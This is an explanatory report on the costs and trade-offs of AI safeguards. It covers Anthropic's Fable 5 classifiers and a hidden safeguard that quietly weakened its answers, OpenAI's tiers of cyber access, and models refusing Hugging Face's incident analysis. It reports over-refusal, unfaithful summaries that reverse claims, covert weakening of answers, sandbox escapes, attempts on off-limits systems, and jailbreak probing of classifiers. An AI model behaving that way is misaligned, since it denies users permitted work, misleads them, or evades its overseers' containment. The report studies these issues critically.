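Safety training can also make a model misreport what a document claims. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents in the style of an official report. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, with one claim agreeing with what models had learned and the other conflicting with it. They asked 22 models for summaries and counted how often each model reported the claim as written. A summary with a separate disclaimer still counted as faithful.

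Every model did worse on the conflicting claims. The gap was 3.8 percentage points for a version of Tulu 3, an open model, trained without safety data, and 32.3 points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude summarised the documents without conflicting claims almost perfectly, so it was able to do the task. A historian of medicine who asked for a summary of a false health claim might get a corrected or softened version, which is useless for studying what people once believed.

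The models failed in different ways. On documents about health misinformation, social bias and similar subjects, the largest Tulu 3 model reversed the claim without warning 46.9% of the time after training on people's preferences, up from 6.2% at the previous training stage. Claude Sonnet mostly refused, which users can at least see, and reversed the claim in only 1.3% of cases. Asking models to reason first often made the results worse. Claude then tended to treat the document as a parody or a thought experiment, while GPT-4o's reasoning often gave no sign that it was about to change the claim.

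The official style of these documents probably made the problem look more severe than it usually is. When seven models summarized 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, their summaries were unfaithful 37% to 46% of the time, mostly because they softened the claim. Only two of 4,592 responses reversed the claim.

Zahraei and colleagues also tested the cause by training a Llama model with and without safety data. Without it, the gap on the safety-related subjects narrowed by 7.5 points after preference training, but the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, so safety data explains only part of the problem. Rewriting the preference data to favour faithful summaries halved the overall gap. Instructing models to be faithful helped most of them but made five out of fifteen worse.

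In the same experiment, models trained without safety data scored 59.1 on general capability tests after preference training, compared with 64.3 for models trained with it. This fits poorly with the idea that safety training makes models less capable. The safety examples may also have taught useful general habits, or the models trained without them may simply have had less data to learn from.

### When safety scores rise with capability

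Across models, many safety scores rise with capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on tests that researchers use to measure safety. A negative correlation between the two rankings means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

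| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral rules | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Science questions for research on supervising very advanced AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
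| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four tests in the table tracked capability at least as closely as ordinary capability tests did. A company could therefore practise safetywashing by training a bigger model and reporting its better TruthfulQA score. The correlations also mean that the supposed trade-off does not exist for some kinds of safety, because a model that knows more repeats fewer falsehoods. It does exist for flattery, since the more capable models flattered users more even though no one had weakened their safeguards.

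Huang and colleagues used GPQA to measure how much reasoning ability a model loses to safety training, but other researchers use the benchmark in work on safety. If GPQA is treated as a measure of safety, the drop in the model's score after training on DirectRefusal means that the training made the model less safe.

The two studies are compatible because Ren and colleagues compared different models, while Huang and colleagues compared the same model before and after one round of training. Larger models can be better at both reasoning and safety even though a badly designed round of training would damage the reasoning of any of them. The 26 models date from 2024 or earlier, but *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found something similar in a comparison of 32 newer ones. The three that best resisted attempts to extract harmful answers were all reasoning models, two from OpenAI and one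 from Alibaba. The comparison shows that a model can reason at length and still refuse reliably, but not whether these three would have reasoned better with less safety training.

### From small models to the frontier

Most of these experiments used open-weight models much weaker than the frontier, because a controlled comparison requires either access to the weights or enough money to train a model twice. The models' size could bias the results in either direction. Anthropic's experiments of 2021 and 2022 found that the alignment tax shrank as models grew. In the summary experiment, the gap grew with size, from 7.2 points for the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters to 26.1 for the one with 70 billion. The tax measured in a 7-billion-parameter model, whether small or large, is therefore weak evidence about a frontier model.

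Developers could settle much of this by comparing the versions they have from before and after safety training. OpenAI's 2023 comparison of GPT-4's exam scores covered all of post-training, not just safety training, and predated reasoning models. System cards give more detail about the reasons for safeguards than about their effect on capability. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out Claude Opus 4 helping people with basic scientific training to make weapons, and OpenAI's decision to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Several leading developers had also said by August 2025 that they filtered harmful material out of their training data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

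## April to November 2026: Claude Fable 5 and its safeguards

Outsiders rarely get to compare a frontier model with and without its safeguards. Anthropic nearly made this possible in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Over the following weeks, Fable 5's users lost access to some of its answers, and then to the whole model for 19 days. In November, Anthropic released a successor that it had deliberately kept from improving at certain kinds of AI research.

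### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic released the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it gave access only to a limited group of organisations that defend computer networks or maintain critical software. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the company held the model back partly because it was so good at getting past cybersecurity defences. Anthropic said it hoped to offer models this capable to all its users once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

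As with GPT-2 in 2019, the public lost access to a finished model. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that more than two months had passed between the end of training and the public release. He assumed Anthropic was already well into building a smarter version. If so, the delay did little to slow the development of more capable models.

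Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with visible safeguards in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs to copy its abilities). When a request fell into one of these areas, the company's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user saw a notice.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it was no longer sure the narrow block was enough, because models had become better at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapists use such viruses to deliver treatments, but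 the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected to stop fewer harmless requests over time. More than 95% of sessions in Anthropic's early data involved no fallback. The company said Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions.

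Fallbacks were much more common in some kinds of work. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's system card reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a programming test, triggered a safeguard and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Fable 5 still scored only slightly below Mythos 5 on almost every coding test. The two products share the same weights, so the safeguards must account for the difference, and the model had lost no ability.

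Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models on his blog, argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that many users were wrong to compare Fable 5 with Mythos 5, because the public was never going to get Mythos 5. Without Fable 5, they would in practice have been using Opus all of the time instead of 5% of the time. This is a good answer to a programmer whose work seldom touches the blocked subjects, provided that Anthropic really would not have released the model without safeguards. A biologist gained almost nothing from the release but lost nothing, since Opus 4.8 was still on sale at half the price.

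### How the classifiers and the fallback work

Fable 5's classifiers check each request and answer and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and notes saved from earlier conversations. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that something a user never typed can therefore cause a block. For example, an accountant who uploads a drug company's annual report might lose access to Fable 5 because of a paragraph on toxicology.

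In Anthropic's apps, Opus answers the blocked request in the same conversation, under a label with its name. It then handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback, because the classifiers recheck the original request, which is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses until they edit the message or choose another model. Programmers who connect through the API get no fallback unless they set one up. Their software receives a notice that the model has stopped, which can interrupt an automated job.

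Anthropic also charges for a request when a classifier for biology, distillation or AI development blocks it before Fable 5 has written anything. The company says that this makes coordinated attacks on its safeguards more costly, and that its false positive rates are lowest in these categories. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage.

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a scale from clearly harmless requests to clearly harmful ones. In cybersecurity, the classifiers block harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of software exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, such as one to find the flaws in a program, which an attacker or a defender might make. Finally, they block requests that are probably harmless but sit next to the ambiguous ones on the scale. Anthropic calls this band the "safety margin".

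The margin exists because classifiers make mistakes and people try to fool them. A user may reword a request until it only just gets past the classifier. If the classifier blocks only harmful requests, even a small error lets something harmful through. With a wide margin, it also blocks harmless requests that are close to harmful ones, so the same error probably releases only a harmless answer. Anthropic distinguishes such minor jailbreaks from narrow ones, which release a particular harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which release a wide range. It made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than in any previous launch, knowing that this would block many more harmless requests.

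Classifiers can be less intrusive than this. In early 2025 Anthropic's researchers published measurements of an earlier system, Constitutional Classifiers. The developers train its classifiers on examples of permitted and forbidden requests, which a language model generates from a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content is allowed. A prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by invited testers but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The improved version reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary users' traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

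In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer version of its classifier system increased computation by only about 1% and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. To save computing power, it ran a lightweight check on every conversation and sent only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Both versions targeted a narrow range of dangerous material. Fable 5's classifiers had to cover most of biology and much of cybersecurity, so much of their greater intrusiveness came from Anthropic's decision to block more.

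### Why an accurate classifier stops mostly harmless users

Even a very accurate classifier can stop far more harmless requests than harmful ones if harmful requests are rare. To take invented numbers, suppose that people send a model 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It classifies about 99.5% of all requests correctly, but it stops about 5,000 harmless requests, or about 50 for every harmful one it catches.

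If the developer then announces an 85% cut in false positives, leaving about 750, it could have achieved this either by training the classifier to distinguish the requests better or by making it more lenient.

| Invented classifier | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Better at telling requests apart | 99 | 1 | 750 |
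| More lenient | 80 | 20 | 750 |

Users with harmless requests would find the two new classifiers equally good, but the lenient one lets through 20 times as many harmful requests as the original. Judging a safeguard therefore requires knowing both how many harmless requests it stops and how many harmful ones it misses.

It also matters whether a figure counts requests or sessions. If a session contains ten requests and each has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, about 4.9% of sessions will include at least one. The same classifier can therefore have a rate of one request in 200 and about one session in 20. In practice the blocks are not independent. A person planning a holiday might never see one, while a virologist might see one every time, and an average over all users does not show this difference.

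Anthropic reported that outsiders in a rewards programme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and found none. An outside partner also sent the model single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and it complied with none. However, Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. These results suggest that the safeguards were hard to defeat, but they do not show what share of harmful requests the safeguards missed in ordinary use.

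### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5's fourth restriction, on building frontier language models, was the hidden one. It covered work such as assembling the data and software for pre-training, linking many chips for a training run or designing AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage of the 319-page system card in which Anthropic disclosed the restriction. Anthropic would weaken Fable 5's own answers to these requests rather than pass the requests to another model.

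Anthropic named three ways to weaken the model's answers. It could alter the prompt before the model read it. It could use steering vectors, sets of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its output in a chosen direction. Or it could apply a small amount of extra training that changes the model's behaviour without retraining all its weights. The unweakened model still existed for other requests, so the loss of ability was not permanent. But the people affected would have received answers that Anthropic had deliberately made worse than the model could give. That fits the gamers' meaning of "nerf" better than almost any earlier complaint about a language model.

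The company estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It could still affect a large share of those organisations' requests. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, for instance, the restriction would weaken about three in ten of their requests.

Anthropic explained the restriction in a passage of the system card that Interconnects quoted. It said it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this danger was. It noted that its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models.

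*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic gave a more practical reason for hiding the restriction: people can probe a visible safeguard. If a notice appears whenever a request is blocked, a user can keep rewording the request until no notice appears. The developer must then make the safeguard robust against this, which takes time, or block a wider range of requests, which stops more harmless work. Without notices, a user cannot easily tell which wording succeeded. Anthropic said it could therefore aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. But users who do not know they have met a false positive cannot report it, so nobody outside the company could have checked this claim.

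The protest began within hours of the release. Lambert found the visible safeguards frustrating but thought that Anthropic was entitled to use them and was being consistent. He objected to the concealment, and called an AI model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned". He said he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field, and asked why Anthropic had not simply used a visible classifier for AI research too. In a post that Goldman quoted, he called the policy "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety".

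Dean Ball, a former technology policy adviser in Trump's White House, worried that the policy would damage the reputation of safety work. He wrote that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Critics had made that argument since 2023, mostly about laws that the companies had asked for or might benefit from. They could now cite a company that had built a restriction on potential competitors into its own product and justified it partly as a safety measure.

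Behnam Neyshabur, who had jointly led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, objected on behalf of people outside the industry. He suggested that researchers working on cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get poor help when their projects required advanced AI, and he thought keeping such capabilities in a few hands would slow science. The restriction did not cover ordinary machine learning, and Anthropic said the vast majority of such work was unaffected. It would have applied to medical researchers only if they tried to build something close to a frontier model, though it could also have affected others by mistake, without their knowledge.

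Jeremy Howard, who had reported academics' scepticism about withholding GPT-2 in 2019, argued that the policy would not achieve its own aim. He regarded Anthropic as the leading laboratory and said it would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried. The frontier would therefore keep advancing, and Anthropic's lead would grow. He proposed that the laboratory with the best model agree not to use it for frontier research but let everyone else do so, in which case, he wrote, the frontier would by definition not advance.

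Howard's objection is stronger than his proposal. A restriction on customers cannot slow a company that exempts itself. But under his rule, a rival could use the leading model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier. The frontier would stay where it was only if every rival stopped once it caught up. Outsiders would also have to check how the leading company used its model internally. The proposal might narrow the gap between companies, but that is a different aim from slowing AI down.

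On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, with a notice, and that API users would receive a reason for each refusal. In a passage that Mowshowitz reproduced, the company warned that the change would cause more false positives for a time, because users could work around a visible safeguard more easily. Telling all users when a restriction applied would therefore mean that some lost good answers.

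Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully repair the broken trust. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Anthropic kept the category, and a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that America and its allies had an advantage in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and that the safeguards kept adversaries from using Claude to erode that advantage. By September the company's list of blocked work included writing low-level software for "certain non-standard chips".

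This explanation partly supports Ball's point. Anthropic had first defended the restriction by citing developers with weaker safeguards, and it now added competition between countries as a reason. The restriction also served its commercial interest in not helping rivals. But Anthropic had itself disclosed the policy, though deep in a long document, and it gave up the concealment after one day of criticism, which counts against the charge of a plot. It never published a measurement of how much the restriction slowed anyone, so the main benefit it claimed is unproven, as is the harm to science that Neyshabur feared.

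### The government's objection

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States. They took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

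Anthropic says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, but maintains that weaker models could produce the same results. Customers had complained for three days that the safeguards were too strong when officials stopped the release because they judged them too weak. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* had already reported cybersecurity experts' warnings that the guardrails might not be sufficient.

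Both complaints could be correct. The classifier in the invented example stops 5,000 harmless requests and still misses a harmful one. A developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, but it needs a better classifier to reduce both. Anthropic and the government also disagreed about what counted as a failure. Anthropic considered the behaviour in question routine defensive work, which it had blocked only as a precaution. On that view, somebody had got past the precautionary block without reaching anything dangerous. Officials had no agreed standard for deciding whether that was good enough.

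The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a stricter classifier, which it acknowledged would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the renamed American AI safety institute, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did hold that view of the old safeguards, the decision to suspend access looks harder to justify, but this account of its view comes from Anthropic.

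For most users, the suspension was a larger loss than the classifiers had been. It stopped all use of Fable 5 for 19 days, while fallbacks had affected fewer than 5% of sessions. At that rate, and with constant use, fallbacks would take more than a year to affect as many sessions. The suspension took away access without changing the model or how readily it answered. It came from an administration that had taken office promising to remove obstacles to American AI.

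Afterwards, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond what existing tools can do, how many kinds of harmful task it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A technique that only lets a user do what a weaker public model already allows would score low on the first criterion. The scale might have shortened the dispute in June, though officials would still have had to decide what score justified withdrawing a model from public use.

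Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. The company wanted binding rules that applied equally to all frontier developers.

### Fewer false positives, from August to November

Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on 7 August. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked a range of experts for comments, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reported that, in its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users could now expect Fable 5 to help with laboratory results, symptoms and school biology, and health workers could get more help with clinical tasks. Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company still barred work such as virology and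 toxicology. It passed these requests to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 in this role. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

Fable 5.1 followed in September and Fable 5.2 in November. According to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*, Anthropic claimed that its new cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1 produced 60% fewer false positives. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gave the figures for Fable 5.2.

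| Model and date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | More than 95% | Sessions without a fallback |
| Fable 5, June | About 0.03% | Traffic that the hidden safeguard would affect |
| Fable 5, August | About 85% lower | Biology fallbacks |
| Fable 5.1, September | 60% lower | False positives in cybersecurity |
| Fable 5.2, November | About 55% lower than Fable 5.1 | All blocks |
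| Fable 5.2, November | About 60% lower than Fable 5.1 | Cybersecurity blocks |
| Fable 5.2, November | About 40% lower than Fable 5.1 | Biology blocks |

Anthropic produced every figure in the table, and none of them shows how many harmful requests the classifiers missed. In August, it said only that it had verified the new biology classifier would "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. It described Fable 5.2's safeguards as no less robust than Fable 5.1's. These statements suggest that the classifier got better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, like the second classifier in the invented example, but outsiders cannot rule out that it just became more lenient.

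The reductions can't simply be multiplied into one figure for the whole period, because some are in false positives and others are in all blocks, including those the classifier was right to make. The number of blocks can also fall without any change to the classifier, for example if frustrated biologists stop asking Fable 5 about biology.

With Fable 5.2, blocks fell by 60% in cybersecurity, 40% in the other area and 55% overall. If other categories were negligible, about three-quarters of the earlier blocks were in cybersecurity. So after the biology update, the safeguards probably interrupted programmers and security staff much more than students. Security professionals objected to such limits, and OpenAI also sorted its users into tiers of access to cyber capabilities.

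Anthropic had acknowledged in its account of Fable 5.1 that the classifiers would still block some harmless work. It had chosen a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable. Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. In Jordan's August tests, which were independent of Anthropic, a classifier stopped Opus 5 on 17.4% of a deliberately hard set of harmless prompts. If the same pattern held on those prompts, Fable 5.1 would have been blocked at least as often.

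Professionals gradually got another way to avoid the blocks. At launch, Anthropic planned to give a small number of life scientists a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, so the obstacle for professionals became getting access rather than refusals.

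The safeguards also reduced privacy. At launch, Anthropic required business customers to let it keep all their Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, so that it could detect attacks spread across many requests and find false positives. It promised not to train Claude on the data. A law firm or hospital that cannot let a supplier keep its records might therefore have been unable to use the model. By November, some customers were testing a system that stores the records and runs the monitoring on their own infrastructure. Eligible customers could use the models without the 30-day retention before adopting that system.

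The new models became less likely to escape a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. This safety improvement did not depend on blocking users. Anthropic placed several of the models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also became Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, so better behaviour did not require a weaker model overall. But the 5.2 models said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic acknowledges makes it harder to predict how they will behave outside one.

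Help Net Security reported that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5.2's gains during training in some skills that could speed up AI development. These included improving the design of language models and optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out a chip's calculations. Anthropic said the model performed about as well as Opus 5.5 in these areas and that related skills, such as programming over many steps, were unaffected. It did not offer outsiders a copy trained without the limits, so they cannot check how much ability the model lost or whether the loss spread to other skills.

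Fable 5's hidden safeguard weakened the model's answers to certain requests, and Anthropic could remove it without retraining the whole model. The new limits are in the underlying model that Fable 5.2 shares with Mythos 5.2, so they also apply to vetted customers who get the less restricted version. If Anthropic's own researchers use the same model, they face the limits too. That would partly answer Howard's objection, but the company could train another version for itself.

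## 2026: limits on cyber capability and the defenders' objection

Most of the requests that Fable 5.1 blocked seem to have been in cybersecurity, where harmless and harmful requests are especially hard to tell apart. Suppose someone gives a model the code for a bank's login page and asks it to find flaws, and the model finds that typing a certain string into the password box lets anyone in. An engineer at the bank could use this answer to fix the code, and a thief could use it to get into accounts. Because both would make the same request, the model's developer would need to know who is asking and whose system it is, and the wording seldom proves either.

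Later stages of defensive work look even more like an attack. Engineers may want to see a flaw exploited before they interrupt a service to fix it, then run the same exploit again to check the fix. People investigating a break-in have to read the intruder's commands and malicious code. Anthropic reduced its blocking of biology requests partly by describing harmless uses to its classifier in more detail. That helps less when the same description fits both harmless and harmful uses, so OpenAI began to classify users as well as requests.

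### OpenAI's tiers

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. OpenAI also used classifiers to detect suspicious activity and sent high-risk requests to the weaker GPT-5.2, much as Fable 5 would later fall back to Opus. *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's guide for developers, predicted that these measures would affect "a very small portion of traffic". Security staff are a small portion of users, so the prediction could be correct even if the measures affected many of them.

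OpenAI started a trusted access programme for these users. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses "find vulnerabilities in my code" as its example of an ambiguous request, and acknowledges that earlier restrictions had hindered people acting in good faith. Security researchers who needed a more capable or permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. Vetted users were still not allowed to steal data, create or spread malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests.

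OpenAI added further tiers that spring. Daniel Vaughan's *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, set out the arrangement as of May.

| Tier | How a user qualified | What the user got |
|---|---|---|
| Default | No check | GPT-5.5 with standard refusals |
| Individual | Verifying their identity on an OpenAI web page | Fewer refusals of defensive work |
| Enterprise | A request through the organisation's OpenAI representative | Fewer refusals for a whole team |
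| Security researcher | Invitation and approval | GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model |

The intended uses of GPT-5.5-Cyber included checking fixes, analysing malware and attacking a system with its owner's permission.

Most of these tiers differed in which requests the model refused. But OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier model for its highest tiers, to add cyber capabilities. Vetted users of that model therefore got fewer refusals and also more capability, which OpenAI had added for them rather than removed from the public model.

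On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out "Critical" capability in Astra, a model it had yet to release. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did reach this level, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

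That month OpenAI released a public version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced cyber requests. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reported that OpenAI would first give advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, then widen access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security.

To use Daybreak, an individual needs an eligible subscription, a verified identity, stronger account settings and hardware security keys, which are small devices that prove who is logging in, according to OpenAI's help pages. OpenAI tells developers that customers who want the specialised GPT-6 Cyber model must also specify the project and the internet addresses that will use it. A vetted account would be worth stealing, and these checks make it harder for a criminal to take one over.

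In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about four-fifths. The National CIO Review added that the protections might occasionally interrupt legitimate work but did not say how often, so Astra may simply be refusing more requests of every kind.

### The refused investigation

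In July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. To work out what the intruders had done, the company had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that it first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. The analysis required sending the models large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests. The company then moved the work to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers.

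Hugging Face first named the models that had refused, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, in a longer account published on 27 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The models had "refused a large part of that work", a loss of willingness that was apparently only partial. Fable 5 had returned to the market on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, so Hugging Face encountered the safeguards when they were unusually restrictive.

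OpenAI later acknowledged that its own models had carried out the attack during a test, and confirmed that Hugging Face was already reconstructing events with open-source models when the two companies made contact. This supports the account of the switch to open-source models, but OpenAI could not confirm what Anthropic's models had refused. Hugging Face has an interest in showing that open-weight models are useful, but it wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models, and it passed its complaint to the providers.

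### The "safety penalty"

Cisco Talos centred a broader argument against supplier-imposed safeguards on this incident. Talos is the threat research group of Cisco, which sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in how worried its readers are. Cisco also has ties to the other side of the argument, since OpenAI quotes a Cisco executive in an announcement about wider access to cyber models.

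Few security teams can afford to build a frontier model, so they pay to use a developer's. When it refuses to unscramble malware or explain how an exploit works, an analyst has to do the job by hand while the intruder carries on. Talos calls this lost time the "safety penalty". It argues that attackers avoid the penalty because they can download a model with few restrictions or remove the refusals from another. It says state-sponsored groups did this after developers banned them from hosted models.

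Talos accepts that the penalty was once worth tolerating, because hosted models were so much better than open-weight ones. It thinks open-weight models have now closed most of the gap in reasoning, while the safeguards on the best hosted models have become stricter. Defenders therefore put up with more refusals in return for a smaller advantage over their attackers.

There is some evidence for the defenders' half of this argument, but not much. Talos gives no refusal rate and advises organisations to measure their own. Talos claims that changing models delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face does not report a delay and says that AI analysis let it finish in hours what would usually take days. The blocked attempts must have wasted some time, but nobody has published how much. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also advises investigators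 to plan for refusals, but it relies on Hugging Face's account and adds no new case.

The July attack is even weaker evidence of how criminals behave. According to Talos, OpenAI had removed the guardrails from its model for the test, so the attack did not involve a criminal seeking out an unrestricted model.

There is also evidence that some criminals use the same hosted models as everyone else. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a hacker who used a stolen server as a base for other attacks. The hacker's working files, which the server's owner copied, showed that Anthropic's Claude Code had driven most of the attacks, with some help from OpenAI's Codex. This hacker evidently preferred a commercial product with safeguards to an open-weight model without them, contrary to what Talos would expect. The safeguards failed to stop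 the hacker, which supports the complaint that they obstruct the wrong people, but removing them would have made this hacker's work easier.

### Is trusted access a remedy?

Developers can reply that models with these abilities need some limits. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol difficult tasks without the safeguards used in its products, the model tried in 56% of tests to get into decoy systems that were off limits. By some standards, the safeguards of that summer were also not excessive. In a short test in June, just before responders found Fable 5 too restrictive, Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak for the model.

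The two sides are partly talking about different work. OpenAI's definition of Critical capability concerns finding and exploiting new flaws. Hugging Face wanted help reading a record of a past attack, and Talos's examples also involve understanding existing malicious code. A developer could allow much of this analysis while still refusing to create new attacks. The separation would be imperfect, because a thorough explanation of one exploit can help someone write the next. But this policy would address the best-documented complaint without giving everyone a model that can break into well-protected systems.

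Trusted access is meant to solve the same problem by checking the user. It works well for a company that applies in advance, as long as its staff use the approved accounts during an incident, but it is much less useful to one that discovers its need during a break-in. The July attack lasted from the 9th to the 13th, and in that time a security team would have had to verify its identity, obtain hardware keys or wait for an OpenAI representative to answer. There appear to be no public figures on how long approval takes or how many applicants OpenAI rejects.

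Some defenders may not qualify at all. Botcrawl reported that OpenAI warned, when it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, that it might limit the more permissive models for customers whose data it does not retain and for those who reach the models through another company's platform. OpenAI's reason is that it can see less of who these users are and what they are doing. But a hospital may have chosen such an arrangement because it must keep patients' records private. Identity checks also favour people with an employer and a recognised job title over volunteers who maintain widely used programs, and they do not prove that a user has good intentions.

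Hugging Face found that running GLM-5.2 itself had a second advantage, which was that the attacker's data and the stolen credentials mentioned in it stayed on its own systems. Fewer refusals from Anthropic or OpenAI would not have provided this, because even an approved company has to let its supplier see the evidence.

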